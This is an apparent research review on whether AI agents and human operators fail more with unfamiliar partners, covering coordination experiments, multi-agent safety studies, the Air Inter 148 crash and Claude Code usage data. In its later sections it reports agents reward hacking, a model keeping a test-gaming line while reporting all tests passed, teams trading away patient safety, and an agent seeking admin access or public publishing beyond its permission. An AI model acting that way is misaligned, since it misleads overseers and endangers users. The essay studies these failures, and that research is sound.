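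Partner novelty and task novelty are hard to separate, because a new partner can lead an agent into parts of the task it has never practised. The kitchen and the rules stay the same, but the new partner leaves plates in odd places or arrives a few seconds late. An agent's competence at a task can therefore vary with its partner.

Gessler and colleagues also built kitchens in which conventions do matter. In the simplest, only one cook can see which dish to make. That cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, for a small points penalty, or signal without a penalty, for example by leaving an ingredient on a counter. Self-play agents averaged 154 with their training partners and −55 with strangers, which is worse than the zero that two idle cooks would score. Varied starts raised the score with strangers only to −17.

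More recent experiments show that ordinary self-play still leaves a large gap. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four agents move to four different destinations. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the destinations. Agents scored 990 in self-play and 77 in cross-play.

In Hanabi, scores also drop further when agents play with more strangers. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained agents with a standard method and then formed teams in which every player came from a different training run. Compared with teams trained together, scores fell from 24.5 to 15.5 with two players and from 24.6 to 0.3 with four.

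Changing one training setting can prevent this failure in the same game. When Forkel and colleagues gave agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices varied, two-player agents scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) tested the same change in a game where two agents must pick the same card out of five, and no card stands out as the 0.9 lever does. Strangers still matched no more often than chance.

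### Do strangers crash more often?

Some experiments measure simulated collisions instead of points. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent in self-play, rewarding it for reaching its destination and penalizing it for hitting something or leaving the road. Its collision rate was 1.0% when copies of it controlled all the traffic. When the other road users followed recorded human routes, the rate rose to 2.7%, including 2.1% in which the agent was at fault. The recorded road users could not brake or swerve to avoid the agent, so real drivers would have prevented some of the crashes.

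Other driving studies have found little sign of a problem. *Nocturne* (2022) mixed vehicles from different training runs in the same traffic and found no loss of coordination, but warned that one might appear as agents became more skilled. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also tested agents from separate runs together, and its improvements remained. This may be because a road with marked lanes gives drivers fewer equally good options than a card game gives its players.

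Drone racing is a clearer example of agents that depend on their training partners. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld et al., 2026) trained four simulated drones together. They settled on racing lines that complemented each other and almost never collided. When each drone's policy then raced against copies of itself, the drones completed on average only about 60% of the race before crashing, presumably because identical drones head for the same space.

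In this case, the unfamiliar partner was a copy of the agent itself. Testing agents with their own copies would have exposed the drones' weakness but missed the one in the lever game, where copies always match. Developers who say they tested an agent in self-play may mean that they paired it with copies of itself or with its training partners, and the two tests can give opposite results.

### Why the agent doesn't hesitate

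A person who joins a new team knows that the others are strangers and can ask more questions. A self-play agent usually lacks this information because it selects actions based on its observations, which don't include its partner's identity. If a stranger's hint looks the same as one from its training partner, the agent responds in the same way and with the same confidence.

Carroll and colleagues found some direct evidence of this misplaced confidence. They used their self-play agents to predict human players' next actions, assuming that each person would act as the agent would. The agents were confidently wrong more often than models of human play were, giving almost no probability to the action the person then took.

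Some agents model their partner during a game, but this helps only if they keep updating the model. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a test in which the researchers replaced an agent's partner halfway through. A version of the agent that could not update its beliefs kept treating the new partner as the original one.

Self-play can also train agents not to check that they understand each other. In another cat-and-dog game, which Forkel and colleagues analyse, Bob earns 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can show him the animal, which deducts 3 points, or signal with a light that is either on or off, which deducts none. Showing him the animal always earns 7. A pair that trains together agrees on what the light means and earns 10, so it has no reason to keep the check, which in human conversation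 is called grounding. If half of all pairs choose one code and half choose the opposite, strangers who rely on the light average zero.

An agent trained this way, with access to real equipment or accounts, would probably act on an instruction it had misread as readily as on one it had read correctly. This is an inference, because none of these experiments put people or property at risk.

The results also only partly fit the first-pairing hypothesis, because an agent that no longer learns and keeps no memory between games will still misread the same signal in its hundredth game with a partner. The risk falls only if the partner learns the agent's conventions, as the human cooks began to do.

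## Do language-model agents fail more with agents they do not know?

Language-model agents have two advantages over game-playing agents that learned through self-play. They can explain themselves in ordinary language, and most of them have not practised a task for millions of rounds with one partner, so they have had little chance to develop a private code. They still often misunderstand each other, but so do copies of the same model, which makes it harder to attribute these failures to unfamiliar partners.

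### Copies that fail together

In the maze study by Davidson and colleagues, which covered 32 models, two agents each saw half of a map and had to agree on every move. Each maze was a six-by-six grid with walls in about 30% of the cells, and the shortest route took seven to nine steps on average. The agents could write to each other in any form for up to 50 turns. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the conversation.

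The score measures how far a pair got toward the goal. It equals (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance left from the pair's last valid position. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, one that gets halfway scores 0.5, and one that ends up further from the goal than it began gets a negative score.

Each model first worked alone, sometimes with the full map and sometimes with the two half-maps. An agent with both half-maps has the same information as a pair, so any further drop in a pair's performance comes from having to work together. About half the models solved the full map almost perfectly, and about a third did significantly worse with the two halves.

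Each model then tried 100 mazes with a copy of itself, and nearly every model did worse than it had alone. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini could solve mazes by itself, but two copies of it reached the goal in only 1% of runs. Two copies of the larger gpt-4.1 reached it in 23%. The strongest model, gpt-5, did almost as well as it had alone, with two copies succeeding in 97% of runs.

This result fits poorly with the first-pairing hypothesis. If differing conventions were the main problem, two copies of a model should work well together, because they have the same training and habits. The two copies of grok-3 that confused rows with columns show why they don't. Each had learned both ways of writing a position, but their training had not settled which one to use in this conversation.

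Stronger models were better at settling such things early. In one run, OpenAI's o3 began by explaining its coordinate system and the starting position, and it asked for the cells it couldn't see. In another, gpt-4.1-mini explained only what the map symbols meant. Across 53 pairings, those that did more of this grounding tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for model strength. The correlation doesn't establish that grounding caused the higher scores, and language models did the grading.

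The same-model pairs in the maze study had identical training, but they were also working together for the first time. Every run began without memory of earlier ones, so two copies of gpt-4.1 had no more history together than gpt-4.1 and o3 had. The study can therefore show whether pairing different models makes things worse, but not whether a pair improves after its first task.

### Are unlike partners worse?

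In the mazes, two copies of the same model disagreed less often than two different models did, with odds 0.60 times as high. If different models disagreed in half of their runs, copies would disagree in about 38%. When they did disagree, copies were just as likely as comparable pairs of different models to argue about strategy or the meaning of a term.

Agents that argue more can still get good results, because an objection can catch a mistake. The small model grok-3-mini kept its scores high with most partners, partly because it challenged their wrong moves. Copies of the same model may agree easily because they share the same error.

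If an unlike partner did cause extra trouble, a mixed pair should score below the midpoint between its two members' scores with their own copies. Davidson and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they published scores for 33 mixed pairs, each with either agent speaking first. Averaged over both speaking orders, the mixed pairs came within 0.01 of the midpoint, with about half above it and half below. Some of the individual pairs are far from it:

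| Model A and model B | A with its copy | B with its copy | Mixed, A speaks first | Mixed, B speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| grok-4 and grok-3 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| grok-3 and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| gemini-2.5-flash and claude-sonnet-4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

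Pairs of models from different companies may score slightly lower. The results for claude-sonnet-4 obscure this, because two copies of it sometimes split up and explored the maze separately. The scoring couldn't handle that, so the model's score with its own copy is too low and its mixed pairs look good by comparison. Without claude-sonnet-4, the nine pairs from different companies scored about 0.05 below the midpoint, which is smaller than the margin of error on many of the individual scores.

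The order of speaking mattered more in some pairs. o3 and gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In one run that gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's format. o3 still proposed a coordinate system, but it planned only a move or so ahead and no longer tried to share the whole map.

Davidson and colleagues directly tested the value of a good opening in an experiment they call relay inference. They let o3 start a maze with a weak model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weak model. A single opening message from o3 raised the score substantially. The message mainly gave the weak models a shared way of describing positions. It could not have given away the route, because o3 had seen only half the map.

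The researchers also tested the reverse, letting two weak copies start and then replacing one with o3. This helped less the longer the weak models had been talking, probably because o3 adopted their muddled format. A capable agent therefore helped more by setting the format at the start than by joining later.

### Conventions from shared text

The older self-play agents' scores in Hanabi collapsed when they played with strangers. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had language models play the same game and found no such collapse. Teams of only OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3 points out of 25, and teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. When one Grok-3-mini joined a team of o4-minis, the score was between those two averages.

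The players could not chat, so they must have interpreted each other's hints well enough without discussing them. They could probably do this because models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing. Codes that emerge by accident in self-play differ between training runs, but every model trained on human writing can learn a convention that people have written down many times. Shared text could also make one option stand out among several that the rules of the lever game treat as identical.

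Ramesh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they call their evidence preliminary because they mixed only one pair of models. The language models' scores also had less room to fall. Even when paired with copies of themselves, they scored well below experienced human players, so they had probably never developed the efficient private code that made self-play agents play well with partners they knew but badly with everyone else.

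Shared text doesn't always give models a single convention. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested newer models on a version of the cat-and-dog game. Alice can give up points to show Bob the animal, which leaves a safe 5 points. Or she can signal with a lamp without giving up any points, which earns 10 if Bob guesses right and loses 10 if he doesn't. The researchers told the models that they would play with independently developed agents and should aim for a high score.

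Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used a lit lamp to mean "cat". It wrote that the choice was arbitrary and risky, but signalled anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "light on = dog" as the natural convention and guessed wrong. Overall, mixed pairs scored well below the 5 points for the safe option. When Hayler and colleagues gave both agents the same short set of written principles for coordination, the agents consistently chose the safe option.

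The wording of the game also affected the choice. Some models behaved differently when the researchers renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light" or translated the instructions into German, although the payoffs were the same. Two agents that read the same website in different languages could therefore fail to follow the same convention, even if they would have shared one in a single language.

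Knowing that the partner is a copy did not help either. GPT-5.2 originally paid to show the animal in about 75% of cases. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it paid in only about 5% of cases and turned the lamp on for both animals, so Bob could not tell from the lamp which animal it was. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also failed often in seven of nine small coordination games when they played with their own copies.

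Other experiments with copies have been more encouraging. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that knew they were playing with the same model but could not communicate. In two-player games, they often beat the score expected at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own choice. They did best when they only had to choose the same action, whereas the cat-and-dog players have different jobs and need a code. In larger teams with three possible actions, most models scored below the equilibrium score.

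More capable models have not reliably avoided the problem. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe option in the cat-and-dog game, but several much stronger models did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Mixed teams also coordinated worse than same-model teams in a longer game. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) placed teams in a survival world where they had to gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks required several agents to act at the same moment or in quick succession. Mixed teams earned fewer coordination points, though even the best same-model team earned only 17.5% of those available on the hardest setting. Mixed teams made more progress on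 ordinary tasks, perhaps because the models had different strengths.

Across these games, agents seemed to do modestly worse with partners unlike themselves, though this depended heavily on the task. The agents were playing for points, so a low score harmed no one.

### Strangers who behave well and strangers who don't

The best 2026 models have little trouble with unfamiliar teammates when everyone cooperates. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models on 240 tasks based on sources such as aviation accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. Each model did every task alone with all the facts, then in a team that behaved well, and then in a team where one scripted member caused a problem. The researchers scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for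 a failure of teamwork.

The other team members were different models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and had their own private facts. In the well-behaved teams, the five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded about 96% to 98% of the time. Weaker models succeeded less often, with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b at 65%.

Every model's score fell by 20 to 47 points once a teammate caused a problem. The highest score was 82.2 out of 100, for Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning. When a teammate pushed for an unsafe shortcut, the flagship models nearly always refused, passing at least 93% of those tests. They did much worse when nobody told them anything was wrong. In one simulated surgery unit, a colleague's list put a patient with a latex allergy fourth, although the rules required that patient to go first. GPT-6 Astra was responsible for the next day's schedule but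 never opened the list.

The models also trusted work they should have checked. In one group of tasks, a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record before the tested model took over the session. The flagship models passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they did the same tasks from the beginning. They failed 56 of 165 coding handoffs, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed a line that returned a wrong answer to satisfy a faulty test. It kept the line and reported that all the tests had passed.

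A new partner may be more dangerous because an agent has had no chance to learn whether that partner's work is reliable. But Wu and colleagues did not test the model with a teammate it had worked with before. Familiarity might have led the model to check more carefully or to trust its teammate more.

### More agents or new agents?

Three studies from late 2026 measured results closer to harm, and all of them found that agents can behave worse in groups. Comparing the rate of harm when one agent does a job alone with the rate for a team that has never worked together measures the effect of having several agents. Testing the first-pairing hypothesis requires comparing the new team's rate with the same team's rate after practice. A team could be far more dangerous than a single agent and never improve with practice, in which case newness would explain none of the danger.

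*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a nine-agent team of one project manager and eight programmers. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of at most $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

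With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The test set had 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of them on average. The patients were synthetic, but a hospital that used such a program would put real patients at risk. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

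Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for someone else. The team was less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed cases and try to fix them. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system.

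All nine agents were copies of one model and had no history together, so Srinivasan and colleagues did not vary how similar the agents were or how well they knew each other. But after the manager appointed a safety lead, the team's program became about as safe as the single agent's, even though the team was just as new. Newness was therefore not enough to cause the failure.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic calendar and group bookings. The teams did worse in all four. With a shared computing budget, for instance, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator and 30% as a team.

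The clinic was fully booked, so an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved a routine appointment. When facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 coordinator booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced patient in 85% of cases, compared with 70% for the team. Across all the clinic scenarios that both types of team ran, Opus 5 agents succeeded less often when they could message each other (69.5%) than when they could only read shared notes (81%).

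In the group bookings, some requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in about a third to a half of runs that agent ordered before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% of reruns without it. The rule did not make the agents more familiar with each other, and the researchers did not compare new teams with practised ones.

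Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

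Agents did not need a partner to cheat. One sentence explaining that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Vaid did not compare new teammates with familiar ones. Its closest experiment presented the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own.

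Cheating increased over time in the groups Vaid followed. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the cheat and 30% three rounds later. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so switching agents removed most of the effect.

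## Why are people surprised by automation that is new to them?

A person who supervises an automated system has to predict what it will do next, and newcomers often get this wrong because they have seen only part of what the system can do. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) examines this problem in airline cockpits, where pilots can be surprised when the autopilot fails to act as well as when it does something unexpected. Pilots who move to a new type of aircraft may have flown for decades, so their experience shows how unfamiliar automation can surprise even people who know the job well.

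### How a surprise develops

Modern autopilots have many modes, settings that change how the system responds to the same input. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is taken in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is an everyday example. These errors are harder to avoid when the mode changes without any immediate action by the pilot, which can happen because of an earlier instruction, the autopilot's internal logic or something its sensors detect.

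Mode confusion, the misunderstanding that leads to such errors, takes two forms in the definition that Rosenkrans (2008) cites in the magazine *AeroSafety World*. Pilots may believe the system is in a different mode from the actual one, or they may not fully understand how the automation behaves in certain modes. Reading the display more carefully would help a pilot who is wrong about the mode, but not one who misunderstands what the mode does.

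Cockpit displays show the current mode, but only crudely. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally noticed a misunderstanding only when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend. By then they might have little time to recover. One pilot told them that changes could always go unnoticed "unless you stare at it".

Pilots also start work with gaps in their mental model, their understanding of how the system behaves in different situations. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on ordinary flights. A pilot may therefore first encounter a less common mode with passengers on board. Airlines disagreed about which modes were basic. Modes with the same purpose also had different names on different aircraft, so habits from one cockpit could mislead a pilot in another.

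Most surprises do no harm, because a skilled crew notices and corrects them. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* treats them as a nuisance unless the automation takes the aircraft outside its safe or permitted limits. The danger is greater when the crew is already busy. Woods and Sarter point out that unusual or fast-moving situations require more monitoring and communication, so a system that is hard to use adds work when pilots are least able to handle it.

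### Air Inter Flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in the dark, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes the flight as uneventful until the approach. The pilots had planned to use the instrument landing system for one end of the runway, then circle round and land from the other. The controller expected a direct approach, in which pilots navigate by a radio beacon and manage the descent themselves. Neither side knew of the difference until the pilots announced their plan and the controller warned them of a delay.

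The pilots switched to the direct approach and accepted radar guidance to shorten it, but the guidance did not line them up with the runway in time. They then had to turn onto the right track, prepare the plane for landing and start descending, all at once.

To start a descent in the A320, a pilot dials a number into the autopilot. The number could stand for an angle or a vertical speed, depending on which one the pilot had selected with a push-button, so "33" could mean a descent at 3.3 degrees or at 3,300 feet per minute. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) explains that the unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display.

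The two readings produce very different descent rates. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so a plane descending at an angle θ with a ground speed of v knots loses about 101.3 × v × tan θ feet per minute. The published approach required about 800 feet per minute, which is a 3.3-degree descent at 137 knots.

| Meaning of "33" | Descent rate | Time to descend from 5,000 to 2,620 feet |
|---|---|---|
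| Angle of 3.3 degrees | about 800 feet per minute | about 3 minutes |
| Vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute | about 43 seconds |

The plane began its descent in the right place but too fast, at 3,300 feet per minute. According to RVS's summary, *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, it descended from 5,000 feet and hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, at a point where it should have been at about 4,300 feet.

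The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), a chapter of the official report on Air Inter Flight 148, rates it "quite probable" that the pilots either confused the autopilot's vertical speed and angle modes or entered the wrong number, perhaps by mechanically repeating a figure from their briefing. It rates a fault in the autopilot's control panel as very improbable, but does not rule it out. Some accounts, such as WordDisk's *Air Inter Flight 148*, nevertheless state as fact that the pilots entered 33 for an angle while the autopilot was set to vertical speed.

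Whatever started the steep descent, the pilots had several signs that something was wrong. The plane was descending at four times the normal rate, its nose was unusually low and it was gaining speed. But both pilots were concentrating on their horizontal position. They skipped many required call-outs, did not check their height against their distance from the beacon, and hardly spoke to each other. The plane also had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted them in time.

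The same captain had noticed a similar problem seven weeks earlier. On 4 December 1991, an A320 he was flying began to descend at 5,000 feet per minute as it approached its selected altitude. He overrode the autopilot and levelled off. The airline and the manufacturer never explained the descent, though they suggested a sudden change of wind or his use of the airbrakes as possible causes. He may have been watching his height then because the plane was about to level off, whereas near Strasbourg he was watching his track.

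This suggests that one pilot's faulty understanding of the autopilot was not enough to cause the accident. *Models of Automation surprise* describes a field study that compared two explanations of automation surprises, one based on the thinking of individual pilots and the other on how people and equipment together make sense of a situation. The data fitted the second explanation well. Near Strasbourg, too, the design of the controls, the late change of plan and the lack of conversation all seem to have contributed.

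### Was inexperience to blame?

The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61. The Commission of Investigation's *Steps Taken and Additional Recommendations* (1993) reports that neither had flown a new-generation aircraft before and that both were used to crews of three. The investigators found a probable link between this inexperience and the pilots' failure to notice the error. They concluded from accident statistics and studies of cockpit design that pilots need about a year to master such aircraft.

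A general lack of skill is a less likely explanation, at least for the captain, who had 8,806 flying hours and had often used Strasbourg airport. The Commission d'enquête's *Accident survenu le 20 janvier 1992 près du Mont Sainte-Odile*, the French original of the report, records that he exceeded the required standard in his A320 training. But he had flown the A320 as captain for only about 15 weeks.

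We can learn little from the accident about pilots who are new to each other. The Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) gives each pilot's hours on the A320, but not whether the two had flown together before. The investigators considered the crew's poor teamwork one of the main causes, but pilots who have known each other for a long time can also work together badly.

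We also cannot tell from a single accident how much inexperience raised the risk. As with the NTSB's accident figures, we would need to know how often two inexperienced pilots flew together without an accident. When an airline introduces a new aircraft, all its pilots are new to it at first, so such pairings may have been common on safe flights too. Air Inter nonetheless changed its rules within three months, and from April 1992 it no longer paired two pilots who each had fewer than 300 hours on the A320, or 500 hours for those with little earlier flying experience.

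### First encounters with rare situations

If his other A320 flights lasted about an hour, as Flight 148 did, the captain had already made around 160 flights with this autopilot. But he may have had little practice with this kind of approach. The investigators noted that he seemed reluctant to fly it, that pilots seldom flew such approaches in normal service, and that training had concentrated on automatic approaches and equipment failures.

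Parts of a system can therefore remain new to a pilot for a long time. Suppose a situation has probability p of arising on each flight, independently of other flights. The chance that a pilot first meets it on flight n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because it must not arise on the first n − 1 flights and must then arise on flight n.

| Flight number | Situation on 1 flight in 2 | Situation on 1 flight in 20 | Situation on 1 flight in 200 |
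|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Common situations come up almost at once, but after 138 flights about half of pilots still won't have met the rarest one. If people are most at risk the first time they meet a situation, the danger from common situations is concentrated in the first few flights, while the danger from rare ones is spread over hundreds.

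Training changes this pattern because instructors mostly teach the common situations. This removes much of the danger from a pilot's first flights and leaves the rare situations to cause surprises later. People who start using an AI agent usually get no comparable training, so their surprises should be more concentrated in their first few sessions. This is a prediction, not a finding from the studies discussed here.

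Designers can look for some of these surprises in advance. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) proposes describing both the system and the operator's mental model of it as states with rules for moving between them. A program then searches for any sequence of events after which the two descriptions disagree.

Suppose an A320 pilot's mental model contains only the angle setting. The search would start with the real system and the mental model both set to an angle, then simulate pressing the button and entering 33. The real system would descend at 3,300 feet per minute, but the mental model would predict a descent of 3.3 degrees, so the search would reveal the problem in two steps. It would miss the mistake of a pilot who understands the button but wrongly believes he has pressed it, unless the designer also included that mistake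 in the model.

### Surprises with AI agents

Woods and Sarter found that automation was most likely to surprise people when it acted without an immediate instruction, it gave weak feedback, and its users had gaps in their mental models of it. All three conditions can easily apply to AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it.

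An agent may pursue a reasonable goal by a method its user would never have chosen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two examples from inside the company. In one, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing information and tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the other, it failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked both actions.

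Users can also misunderstand their own settings. Claude Code lets them write rules that allow certain commands to run without approval. Many users have rules that allow any command that starts Python. Such a rule is almost the same as allowing every command, because a Python program can run other commands. A user who thinks the rule covers only harmless scripts has a gap in their mental model much like a pilot's.

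Agents have one advantage over older autopilots in that they can ask what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

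An AI agent's surprises are harder to search for in advance than an autopilot's. An autopilot has a fixed set of modes, but nobody can list everything a language model might do in response to an open-ended request. Rushby's method could still check an agent's permission settings, since these follow fixed rules.

### How new users supervise an agent

In the first of its two usage studies, published in February 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

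Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, people's greater caution in early sessions should offset some of the danger of an unfamiliar agent.

The figures have other possible explanations, though. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And users who had bad experiences may have left before reaching 750 sessions, just as surgical pairs who work badly together may split up.

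A low interruption rate doesn't show that a session is going well. The pilots of Flight 148 did not intervene because they had not noticed anything wrong. A new user who interrupts less may be having fewer problems or noticing fewer of them.

Asking people to approve every action protects them only if they can recognise a dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Even when the command appeared early in the session, only about 17% did. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of requests.

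Claude Code has changed since the February study. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans have used an automated check by default, which allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. In the same test, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. But new users now see fewer approval requests, so they may have fewer chances to learn how the agent works before they let it run alone.

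### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

The second study, published in June 2026, covers about 400,000 sessions. Anthropic used Claude to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a scale from novice to expert. A senior engineer with a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at that task. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce. The ratings don't show how familiar a user was with the agent, so the study shouldn't be read as a comparison of new and experienced users.

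| Measure | Less experience | More experience | Type of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with no manual approval | about 20% | over 40% | Using the agent |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% | Using the agent |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% | Knowing the task |
| Troubled sessions the user abandoned | 19% | 5–7% | Knowing the task |

The table's two lower rows compare novices with everyone else, except that the verified-success figures cover users rated intermediate or above. A session was a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. A session was troubled if it showed clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed completely and produced no code.

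Intermediate users did nearly as well as experts, so most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond the novice level. The researchers compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, subject and month, and distinguished software workers from other users, so differences in task choice explain less of the gap than they otherwise might.

However, the expertise ratings partly depend on the results. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. If a session goes badly for some other reason, the user may make more mistakes and receive a lower rating, which could explain some of the apparent effect of expertise.

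Being new to the agent could still matter within these groups. A novice at the task may have used Claude Code for months, and an expert may be using it for the first time. To separate inexperience with the agent from inexperience with the task, researchers would have to compare users' first and later sessions at the same level of task knowledge.

### Do inexperienced users cause more harm?

Neither usage study can answer this question. A failed session is not necessarily harmful, because a novice who gives up before the agent writes any code may have avoided a worse result. A session can also look successful even though its code later causes damage. Anthropic did not observe what happened to the work after each session.

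Experts may take on more risk with each instruction. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice. If every action had the same small chance of causing harm, the expert's instruction would be about 2.4 times as risky. Experts may make up for this by giving clearer instructions and catching more mistakes, but the studies did not measure whether either reduces harm.

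The February study estimated how dangerous agents' actions were in a sample of other companies' and developers' use of Anthropic's models, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. But the researchers could not see how experienced those users were. Their figures on experience came from Claude Code and did not include a measure of harm, so the study cannot show whether new users cause more harm.

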